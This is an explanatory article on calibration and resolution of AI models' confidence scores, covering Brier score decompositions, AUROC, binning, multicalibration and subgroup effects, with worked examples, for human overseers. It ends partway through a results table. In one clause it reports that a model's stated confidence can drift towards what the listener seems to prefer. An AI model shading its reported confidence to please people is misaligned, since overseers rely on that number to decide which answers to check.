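# Calibration and resolution: what human overseers need from a model's confidence

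## Model confidence and the decisions it is meant to inform

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to one of its answers being right. A language model that names a drug dose and adds "90% sure" has given a confidence of 0.9, and so has an image classifier that assigns 0.9 to "malignant". Many AI systems are useful but still need supervision, so someone has to decide whether to accept, check, change or reject each answer. That person is the overseer, who might be a radiologist, content moderator or fact-checker. Confidence matters because it is one of the few things about a single answer that the overseer can see before finding out whether the answer is right.

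A model's confidence can be good in two ways. It can be calibrated, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. It can also have resolution, which roughly means that it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Confidence can have either quality without much of the other, and people who ask whether a model's confidence is "reliable" often do not say which they mean.

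### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. The most direct source of confidence is the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) take the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that a long answer does not score lower just because it is long. This requires almost no extra computation, but it does require access to the probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

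A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce certain words, not how likely those words are to be true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a biased coin that lands heads six times in ten. A model trained only to continue text will give "heads" whatever share it had in the training text, and models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. A model trained further to give the best answer should put all its probability on "heads", because guessing heads every time wins most often. Neither probability matches the coin's actual 0.6 chance of landing heads. Some of the probability also goes to other wordings, such as "the coin landed on heads", which slightly lowers the probability of "heads".

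The token probability of an answer also depends heavily on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed and measured each answer's token probability in different contexts. The probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

The alternative is to ask the model, typically for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Any model that writes text can do this with a few extra tokens, and Wagner and Abend argue that it is the sound method in principle, since the stated probability is then about the world and not about wording. In practice, the stated number is itself generated text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built on a core of 120 papers, describes a general tendency towards high,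 round numbers. The number also changes with the phrasing of the request and can drift towards what the listener seems to prefer.

A third source of confidence is how often the model gives the same answer across repeated runs, rather than what it reports about itself. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition behind this work as the idea that a confident model should give stable answers to the same question. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used this method at Google DeepMind for a model that checks the facts in single sentences by searching the web. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict as its answer. The confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict, so if all 50 runs were usable and 45 agreed, it was 0.9. Free-form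 answers need an extra step to group different wordings of the same answer before counting them. Running the model 50 times also takes about 50 times as much compute as running it once.

However, a model can give stable answers that are wrong. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three language models mark psychology coursework and exam essays from three British universities, and had them mark 165 of the pieces five times. Claude Opus 4.6 put 98% of those in the same degree class on every run, but across the main test set its marks differed from the human marks by an average of 7.4 points out of 100. Some of that stability came from running the models at the setting that minimises randomness, but in any case repeated sampling can't distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one that is consistently right.

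Researchers have developed many ways to measure a model's confidence. The benchmark in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) covers 27 for medical consultation alone, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among samples and 4 use stated confidence. Studies disagree about which approach is best. Kim and Kang recount that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, that Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang's own experiment suggests one reason for these conflicting results: in 8 of their 20 pairings of model and question set, changing where they read the token probability reversed which of token and stated confidence was better calibrated. A score of 0.8 therefore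 means little until someone has checked how often answers with that score, obtained in the same way, were right.

### Three ways of working with it

The requirements for a model's confidence depend on who or what uses it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives most arrangements of human and model from three basic workflows.

In AI assistance, a person makes the decision with advice from a model. A radiologist, for example, looks at a scan and a vision model's finding, perhaps with a confidence beside it, and writes the report. This is by far the most common arrangement in research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after seeing the model's input. The model's confidence affects the decision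 only through the overseer, who can misread it, ignore it, or trust it too much.

In combination, a rule makes the final decision by merging two judgments. Astronomers have found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. The model's confidence can serve as a weight, so that its classification overrides that of an often-wrong volunteer at a confidence of 0.95 but not at 0.55.

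In delegation, a rule sends each case either to the model or to a person. Online platforms do this when software removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to human moderators. The rule can be as simple as a single threshold. The fact-checking system of Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict on every sentence where its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the rest, 280 of 1,918 sentences, to people. Nobody has to interpret the confidence score in such a scheme, but the score determines which cases the overseer sees, so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97 is accepted without review.

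### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

An overseer who reviews the model's answers one at a time can err by accepting a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, or by rejecting a right one, which they call under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

Reliance in this sense is behaviour, so it can differ from the trust people feel. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. People also sometimes trust an adviser but don't follow the advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence on whether people accept the right answers, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed only the 22 studies they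 found that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour.

Reliance on a model is hard to measure because an overseer who agrees with a correct answer may have been persuaded by the model or may have thought so all along. Many experiments therefore borrow a design from research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Schemmer and colleagues add a step in which the participant answers alone before seeing the advice and answering again. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because otherwise the final answer doesn't show whom the participant relied on.

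The two errors may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers a community health worker with a medical chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the care that was available anyway. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. That argument depends on a decent fallback. A radiologist who overrules a correct warning of a tumour also rejects a correct answer, and that can seriously harm the patient.

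Some researchers also disagree about whether reliance can be judged appropriate in a single case. Schemmer and colleagues cite older work on automation (Wang and colleagues, 2008) that judged reliance by its effect on performance. By that standard, if a machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, always following the machine is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis object that such a person is merely complying. Always following the machine is the better policy if the only alternative is never following it, but it lets through all of the machine's errors, and an overseer is there to catch some of them.

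That hope is called complementarity, meaning that a human and a model together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of a given arrangement on a given task and set of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy and distinguish it from augmentation, where the pair only has to beat the human alone. If a person scores 70% alone and 78% with help from a model that scores 80%, the model has helped, but using its answers alone would have been better. On average, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected showed augmentation without synergy.

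### A thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. The overseer knows this total, perhaps from an earlier test, but cannot tell which answers are right by looking at them.

An overseer who accepts every answer makes 200 errors by letting the wrong ones through, while one who rejects every answer makes 800 by discarding the right ones. Rejecting 200 answers, to match the number known to be wrong, is also worse than accepting everything if the overseer has no way to choose among them. On average, the 200 rejected answers will include 160 right ones and only 40 wrong ones, leaving 160 wrong answers among the 800 accepted, for a total of 320 errors.

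Checking answers does not solve the problem. Suppose the overseer has time to check 100 answers, and a check always reveals whether an answer is right. Any 100 answers picked without further information will contain about 20 wrong ones, leaving about 180 wrong answers in the pile. An overseer who knew which answers to check would find 100 wrong answers in 100 checks, and all 200 in 200 checks.

Overseers can still use overall accuracy to estimate how many errors to expect and to decide whether to use the model at all. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on automation (Talone, 2019), argue that if a model's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the overseer should always follow the model when it is better on average and never when it is worse. Complementarity is then impossible. To do better, the overseer needs information that varies from one answer to the next. In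 *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) list confidence scores, explanations and the person's own sense of how the model behaves as candidates, and they regard confidence as especially valuable.

If the model assigns 80% confidence to each of the 1,000 answers and exactly 80% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues call this marginal calibration, the weakest form, because it holds only for all the cases taken together. An overseer who did not know the model's accuracy learns it from the first confidence figure. The other 999 figures repeat it, so an overseer with time for 100 checks still can't tell which answers to check first.

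Real models can come close to this. In March 2026, Corsi and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in every mark, on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 4,100 times per model. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence averaged 60.1, GPT-5.4's 76.5 and Gemini 3 Flash's 87.9, with standard deviations between 3 and 5.4 points. Claude answered 62 in 56% of its replies. A mark out of 100 is not simply right or wrong, so these figures cannot be calibrated in the way that confidence in the 1,000 answers can. Confidence could still have been lower where the mark was further off, but Claude's bore no relation to the size of its error, and for the other two models higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

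## Calibration and resolution in the Brier score

Weather forecasters had to grade stated probabilities long before anyone asked a language model how sure it was. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. The resulting Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. For a model's answers, let f be the confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over N answers,

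Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − y)²

A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as rain and no rain, so it gives exactly twice these values for a question with two possible answers. Published scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

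Overstating confidence increases a model's expected Brier penalty. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a model that gives it confidence f has an expected penalty of 0.8(1 − f)² + 0.2f², which simplifies to (f − 0.8)² + 0.16. This penalty is lowest, at 0.16, when f is 0.8, and rises to 0.20 if the model claims certainty. Statisticians call a score "proper" when reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty.

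### Murphy's three terms

Similar algebra splits the Brier score into parts. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published the first split in 1963, and Allan Murphy extended it in 1973 to the form most researchers now use. Yates (1982) shows in *External Correspondence* how Murphy's version follows from Sanders's.

Start by sorting the answers by confidence, so that every answer in group k has the same confidence fₖ. Let oₖ be the share of the group's answers that are right. Each right answer costs (1 − fₖ)² and each wrong one costs fₖ², so the average penalty in the group is

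oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Here (fₖ − oₖ)² is the squared gap between the group's confidence and its rate of being right. The quantity oₖ(1 − oₖ) measures how mixed the group is. It is 0 if the answers are all right or all wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half are right. Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its share wₖ of all the answers, gives Sanders's result:

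Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

Murphy compared each group with the overall share of right answers, ō. Without any sorting, the mixture of right and wrong answers would be ō(1 − ō). Sorting reduces it by the variance of the groups' rates around ō:

Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

Both sides equal ō − Σ wₖoₖ², which anyone can check by multiplying out. Substituting the right-hand side into Sanders's result gives Murphy's decomposition:

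Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Calibration error is zero when the share of right answers at each confidence level equals that level. Resolution is zero when every level has the same share of right answers, and largest when each level contains only right answers or only wrong ones. The resolution term uses the confidence values only to sort the answers into groups. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

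Older papers can confuse readers because Sanders used "resolution" for the sum Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ), for which lower is better.

### Four models with the same accuracy

Suppose four models each give 1,000 answers and get 800 right. The uncertainty term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all of them, but they assign confidence differently.

| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
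|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 on 1,000 answers (800 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 on 800 (720 right); 0.4 on 200 (80 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.99 on 800 (720 right); 0.70 on 200 (80 right) | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| D | 1.0 on 500 (500 right); 0.6 on 500 (300 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Model A is the perfectly calibrated but uninformative model from the earlier thousand-answer example. Model B is also perfectly calibrated, but 800 of its answers belong to a group whose accuracy is 0.1 above the overall rate, and 200 to a group whose accuracy is 0.4 below it. Its resolution is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. Model C sorts its answers exactly as B does but overstates its accuracy by 0.09 in the larger group and 0.30 in the smaller one. Its confidence averages 0.932 although only 80% of its answers are right, and its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.09²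 + 0.2 × 0.30², or about 0.024.

Overconfident C still scores better than calibrated A. A model scores better than the constant forecast whenever its calibration error is smaller than its resolution, so enough overconfidence would outweigh the benefit of its resolution. If C's two numbers had been 1.0 and 0.9, its calibration error would have been 0.058 and A would have scored better.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) includes examples from real forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.007, but separated flare days from quiet days poorly, with a resolution of 0.035. Their Brier score was 0.184. Forecasts from Belgium's Royal Observatory had twice the calibration error, 0.014, but their higher resolution of 0.053 gave them a better score, 0.172. Trinity College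 Dublin's forecasts had almost the same resolution as the Belgian ones, but a calibration error of 0.034 gave them the worst score of the three, 0.193.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each confidence level with the observed fraction of correct answers at that level. Someone with a record of C's past answers could relabel 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.70 as 0.4, which would turn C into B and lower its Brier score from 0.144 to 0.12. Recalibration can't improve A, because A gives every answer the same confidence and 0.8 is already the best value for it. Turning A into B would require new information about which answers are doubtful.

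Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, uses this idea to define both terms. Calibration error is how much recalibration improves the score (for C, 0.144 − 0.12). Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than a constant forecast at the overall rate (0.16 − 0.12). The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert conclude that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can never improve resolution.

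Relabelling can make resolution worse, though. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that relabelling that never reverses the order of the levels leaves AUROC unchanged unless it merges levels and so creates ties. Relabelling both of C's levels as 0.8 would give perfect calibration and turn C into A. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also give an example of a model that ends up in A's position even though its input contains the information it needs. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance, and the input shows which is which, but the model scores every case 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated, and ignoring the input accounts for 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25.

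Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, recalibrated an image classifier that labelled 78.3% of its test photographs correctly. They sorted the photographs by the probability the classifier gave to its chosen label, divided them into equal-sized groups, and used each group's accuracy as the new confidence. They estimated the accuracies on half of the photographs and checked them on the other half, since a recalibration tested on its own training data looks better than it is. The new confidence ranged from about 0.995 in the best group to 0.211 in the worst, and on average it was within a percentage point of the observed accuracy.

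They applied the same recalibration to a different signal, which was how much the output varied when they randomly switched off a very small share of the network. The resulting confidence was also calibrated to within about a percentage point. But its Brier score was 0.168, barely better than the 0.170 that a constant confidence of 0.783 would have scored, so the recalibrated signal was very close to model A. The classifier's own probabilities scored 0.115.

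Yates thinks that researchers have focused too much on calibration, and compares two stock analysts. When the first gives a 20% chance of a price rise, prices rise 20% of the time, and when that analyst gives 70%, they rise 70% of the time. With the second, prices always rise after a forecast of 20% and never after a forecast of 70%. Yates would hire the second analyst, whose forecasts separate the two outcomes perfectly, and trade against the forecasts. This only works for an investor who has seen the track record. An investor who took the forecasts at face value would lose money on every trade, and an overseer who has just started using a model is in much the same position. Resolution measures how useful the model's confidence would be if each level were relabeled with the frequency actually observed, which someone still has to work out from past results.

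### Quantities that people mistake for resolution

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For B, the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.4 in 54% of such pairs, and the two tie in another 42%, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. Like resolution, AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so C also gets 0.75. But AUROC does depend on whether right or wrong answers get the higher confidence, so the backwards analyst has an AUROC of 0 despite having the highest possible resolution.

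B and D show that resolution and AUROC can also disagree when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Their resolution and Brier scores are equal, but D's AUROC is 0.81, because all of D's wrong answers are in its lower group. AUROC measures how often a pair is in the right order, whereas resolution uses the square of each group's distance from the overall rate. Neither measure is enough to tell which model is more useful, since D picks out 500 answers that need no checking and B picks out 200 that are more likely wrong than right. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment on judging images of blood cells, makes the general point that two sets of judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions, depending on how high the probability must be before someone acts.

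Sharpness usually means the spread of the confidence values, regardless of the outcomes. A model that gave 1.0 to 500 answers picked at random and 0.6 to the rest would be as sharp as D, with a variance of 0.04. About 80% of the answers in each half would be right, so its resolution would be zero. Its calibration error would be 0.04 and its Brier score 0.20, worse than A's. Variance equals resolution only if the model is calibrated. C's variance is 0.013, a third of its resolution, because its two labels are too close together.

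Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested the stated confidence of 11 models and rightly warned that a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated but "barely informative". They therefore reported how many distinct values each model used and the variance of those values. The random model above would do exactly as well as D on both measures, even though it has zero resolution.

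Papers also use "sharpness" for different quantities, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, uses both "refinement" and "sharpness" for the variance of the forecasts. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, calls that variance "refinement" and uses "sharpness" for Sanders's sum Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ).

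Machine-learning papers most often report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and the rate of being right. Its formula, Σ wₖ|fₖ − oₖ|, omits the squaring in Murphy's term. C's ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.132, so its confidence is off by about 13 percentage points on average. A, B and D all have an ECE of zero, so readers of a paper that reports only ECE cannot tell them apart.

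Accuracy is a separate property, since all four models are equally accurate. Better confidence raises accuracy only when doubt about one answer points to another. If each of B's questions had two options, B could switch its answer on the 200 where its confidence is 0.4, get 120 of them right instead of 80, and raise its accuracy to 84%. On an open-ended question, a confidence of 0.4 doesn't indicate what the right answer is.

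### The covariance version

Yates derived another decomposition that does not require sorting answers into groups:

Brier score = uncertainty + variance of confidence + (average confidence − accuracy)² − 2 × covariance of confidence and outcome

The covariance equals the uncertainty term times the difference between the average confidence on right answers and the average confidence on wrong ones. These averages are 0.85 and 0.60 for B, and 0.961 and 0.816 for C, so covariance, unlike resolution, depends on the labels.

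The squared difference between average confidence and accuracy measures general overconfidence. For C it is 0.132², or 0.017, which is most of the calibration error of 0.024. Subtracting 0.132 from every confidence value would remove that part and lower C's Brier score to 0.127. This requires knowing only the model's overall accuracy and average confidence. The remaining 0.007 comes from the spacing of C's labels, which are 0.29 apart while the corresponding accuracies are 0.50 apart.

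Variance in confidence adds to the score, but covariance with the outcome lowers it, and a constant confidence has no covariance. Hebling Vieira rearranges Yates's terms to show that a perfect score requires confidence to vary exactly as much as the outcomes do, to correlate perfectly with them, and to have the same average.

### Bins, small samples and unequal accuracy

Models A to D each use one or two confidence levels. A model that reports token probabilities may never give the same value twice, which leaves only one answer in each group. Every group is then entirely right or entirely wrong, so the formula gives the model the maximum resolution of 0.16, even if its confidence is random.

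Analysts therefore put nearby values into bins, but this can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers with a confidence of 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.88, of which 78 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to ECE, although the model's confidence is off by ten points in each set and is higher for the less accurate one. Binning also means that the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe found that with few bins the sum overshot the true score by up to 25% for a set of 4,928 sea-temperature forecasts. They add two terms to account for variation within bins, whereas Siegert's terms are differences between scores and add up exactly by construction.

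The choice of bins can change the measured calibration and resolution. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got very different calibration plots. Foulley analysed forecasts for 384 Champions League football matches with three binning methods. For draws, the calibration error was 0.0010, 0.0031 or 0.0099 depending on the method, and the resolution ranged from 0.0036 to 0.0125, although the forecasts and their Brier score were the same.

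Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan recommend isotonic regression, which fits the results with a step function that never decreases and uses its steps as the bins, so the evaluator no longer chooses them. The method assumes that forecasts made with higher confidence are right at least as often as those made with lower confidence. It would therefore put all of the backwards analyst's forecasts in one bin and calculate their resolution as zero.

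No method of binning makes up for a shortage of data. If someone randomly sorts 100 answers from a model with 80% accuracy into ten equal groups, the groups' accuracy rates will differ by luck, and the estimated resolution will average 0.0144. That is more than a third of B's resolution, even though the grouping contains no information about which answers are right. With 1,000 answers, the average drops to 0.0014. Small samples also inflate calibration error, so a small test can make a model look both worse calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is.

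Comparing models of different accuracy needs even more care, because the uncertainty term differs between them. In weather forecasting this term depends on the weather, but when the forecast is whether a model's own answer is right, it depends on the model's accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.0475, so it can score 0.0475 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.95. This score is far better than B's 0.12, even though the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its resolution also can't exceed 0.0475, while a model with 50% accuracy could reach 0.25.

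Yates uses two diagnosticians, who score 0.13 and 0.23, to show how this can mislead. The first looks better, but only 10% of the first's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Forecasting each group's disease rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 on the first group and 0.2475 on the second, so the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast and the second did better.

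The usual correction is the Brier skill score, which is resolution minus calibration error, divided by uncertainty. It is 25% for B and D, about 10% for C and zero for A. In Foulley's football data, the forecasts of home wins and of draws had identical Brier scores of 0.1849, but the skill score was 24.8% for home wins and 1.4% for draws. Dividing by uncertainty puts models of different accuracy on a common scale, but it does not make the estimates equally precise. A thousand answers from a model with 95% accuracy contain only about 50 errors, and any estimate of how well its confidence distinguishes errors from correct answers depends on those 50.

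## Calibrated on average but uninformative on single cases

Murphy's decomposition groups answers by confidence, but an analyst could also group them by subject, language or length. A model that is calibrated under one grouping can be badly miscalibrated under another.

### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration with a function Φ that assigns each case x to a group. Applied to whether a model's answer is right, confidence f is calibrated with respect to Φ if, for every case,

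f(x) = P(the answer is right | Φ(x))

The confidence in each answer has to equal the share of right answers in its group. If Φ puts every case into one group, a calibrated model has to give its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as model A does. If Φ gives each case its own group, f has to equal the probability of being right in that case, which Nalisnick and colleagues call ideal calibration. Grouping by confidence lies between these two extremes.

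Choosing how to group questions raises the reference class problem. A question about inheritance tax in Spain is about law, tax and Spain. If a model gets 65% of law questions right, 40% of tax questions and 80% of questions about Spain, each figure is a defensible confidence for this question. Narrower groups resemble the question more closely but contain fewer past answers, so the model's accuracy on them is harder to estimate.

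Knowing whether one answer was right doesn't show whether the model's confidence in it was correct. If the model gives a confidence of 0.65, 35 of every 100 such answers should be wrong, so one wrong answer is consistent with that confidence. A single wrong answer rules out only a confidence of 1, and a single right answer rules out only a confidence of 0. Testing the 0.65 requires a group of similar cases, and someone has to choose which cases count as similar. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, cite earlier work showing that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general, which is why researchers have turned to guarantees for subgroups.

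Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) motivates it with questions about US state capitals and requests for citations in functional analysis. A model could be underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second, and the errors could cancel when the two are pooled. For each group, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) squares the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, then averages the squares, weighting each level by how common it is. A model is approximately multicalibrated if this average is small in every group. The groups are usually topics, but a group could also contain the cases about which the overseer feels equally sure.

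A list of groups can still leave out the one that matters. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated classifier that gives a set of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, and only 20% of the other subgroup do. If the subgroups are equally large, 60% is correct on average and off by 40 points for every patient. Grouping loss is the average squared distance between the calibrated confidence and the true probability, here 0.4² = 0.16. It is one of two parts of Sanders's sum:

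Σ wₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = grouping loss + irreducible loss

Irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if every confidence equalled the true probability. Grouping loss is therefore the resolution that a model could still gain by telling cases apart. For the cancer patients, the equation is 0.24 = 0.16 + 0.08. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, the constant score lost 0.16 by ignoring its input, and this was also grouping loss.

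Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the cases at each confidence level into regions of similar inputs and compare how often each region has a positive outcome. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for people's birth dates and derived its confidence from the agreement among repeated answers. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only 0.002, so a small average loss doesn't rule out large errors for particular groups.

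### Arithmetic and law

Suppose a model answers 500 arithmetic questions and 500 law questions. It gives every arithmetic answer a confidence of 0.95, and 475 are right. It gives every law answer 0.65, and 325 are right. The model is calibrated in both subjects. Its overall accuracy is 80%, like that of models A to D. Its resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225, so its Brier score is 0.1375, which is better than A's 0.16.

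Its AUROC also looks respectable, at about 0.73. In 52% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one is from arithmetic and the wrong one from law, so the right one has higher confidence. In 5% the subjects are reversed, so the wrong one has higher confidence. In the remaining 43% both answers come from the same subject and have equal confidence. These ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.52 plus half of 0.43.

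A reviewer who handles both subjects can use the confidence values to decide which answers to check. Checking 100 law answers will find about 35 errors, whereas checking 100 at random will find about 20. But a reviewer who knew each subject's accuracy could make the same choice without the confidence values.

A reviewer who handles only law gains nothing from the model's confidence. Every law answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC within law is 0.5, and choosing 100 answers to check by confidence will find about 35 errors, the same as choosing at random. Recalibration can't help, just as it couldn't help model A. Suppose half of the law questions are about contracts, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about tax, where it is right 40% of the time. Then the grouping loss within law is 0.25² = 0.0625. A test for multicalibration would detect the problem if someone had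 listed tax as a group, but not if the list contained only "arithmetic" and "law".

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, λ is 0.43, the AUROC within subjects is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 0.91. With hundreds of small groups instead of two large ones, λ would be close to zero, and the pooled AUROC would depend almost entirely on how well confidence follows the difficulty of the groups.

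### Benchmarks that pool topics

Tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) show how large the effect can be. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 but an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within each task. In the benchmarks the paper analyses, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared different tasks or different agents. A score based only on difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but stayed at 0.5 within tasks. Real monitors that watched the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

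Signals taken from inside a model have the same weakness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several measures of how strongly a model prefers the tokens it writes. One measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 among answers to the same question. Bulut closely reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after four tokens. The reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within the same problem.

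Pooled AUROC can still be useful despite these results, because an overseer with a queue of different questions can use a signal that follows difficulty. But deciding whether to stop a run, or which of five attempts to keep, requires comparing attempts at the same task. The law reviewer needs confidence to separate one law question from another, so the relevant AUROC is the one within law. A useful test set therefore resembles the cases the overseer has to choose among.

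Pooling can also understate discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and sorted the questions into six groups. GPT-5.4's pooled AUROC was 0.649, but its average across the six groups was 0.695. This happens when confidence separates right from wrong answers within subjects but doesn't reflect differences in accuracy between them. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

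In the most striking case in Cacioli's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pooled AUROC of 0.712, but scored 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli cautions against relying on any one model's profile, because profiles computed from two random halves of the questions barely agreed. The averages over all 33 models are more dependable. They were 0.750 for applied subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning.

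### How current models score on both qualities

Most evaluations report either calibration or AUROC for a whole benchmark. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, computed Murphy's terms for 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics and translation. Their "Standard" tasks come from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and their "Hard" tasks from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. After each answer the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and also rated six other things, such as the effort it had spent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The results for confidence in their six main models were:

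| Model | Calibration error, Standard | Resolution, Standard | Calibration error, Hard | Resolution, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
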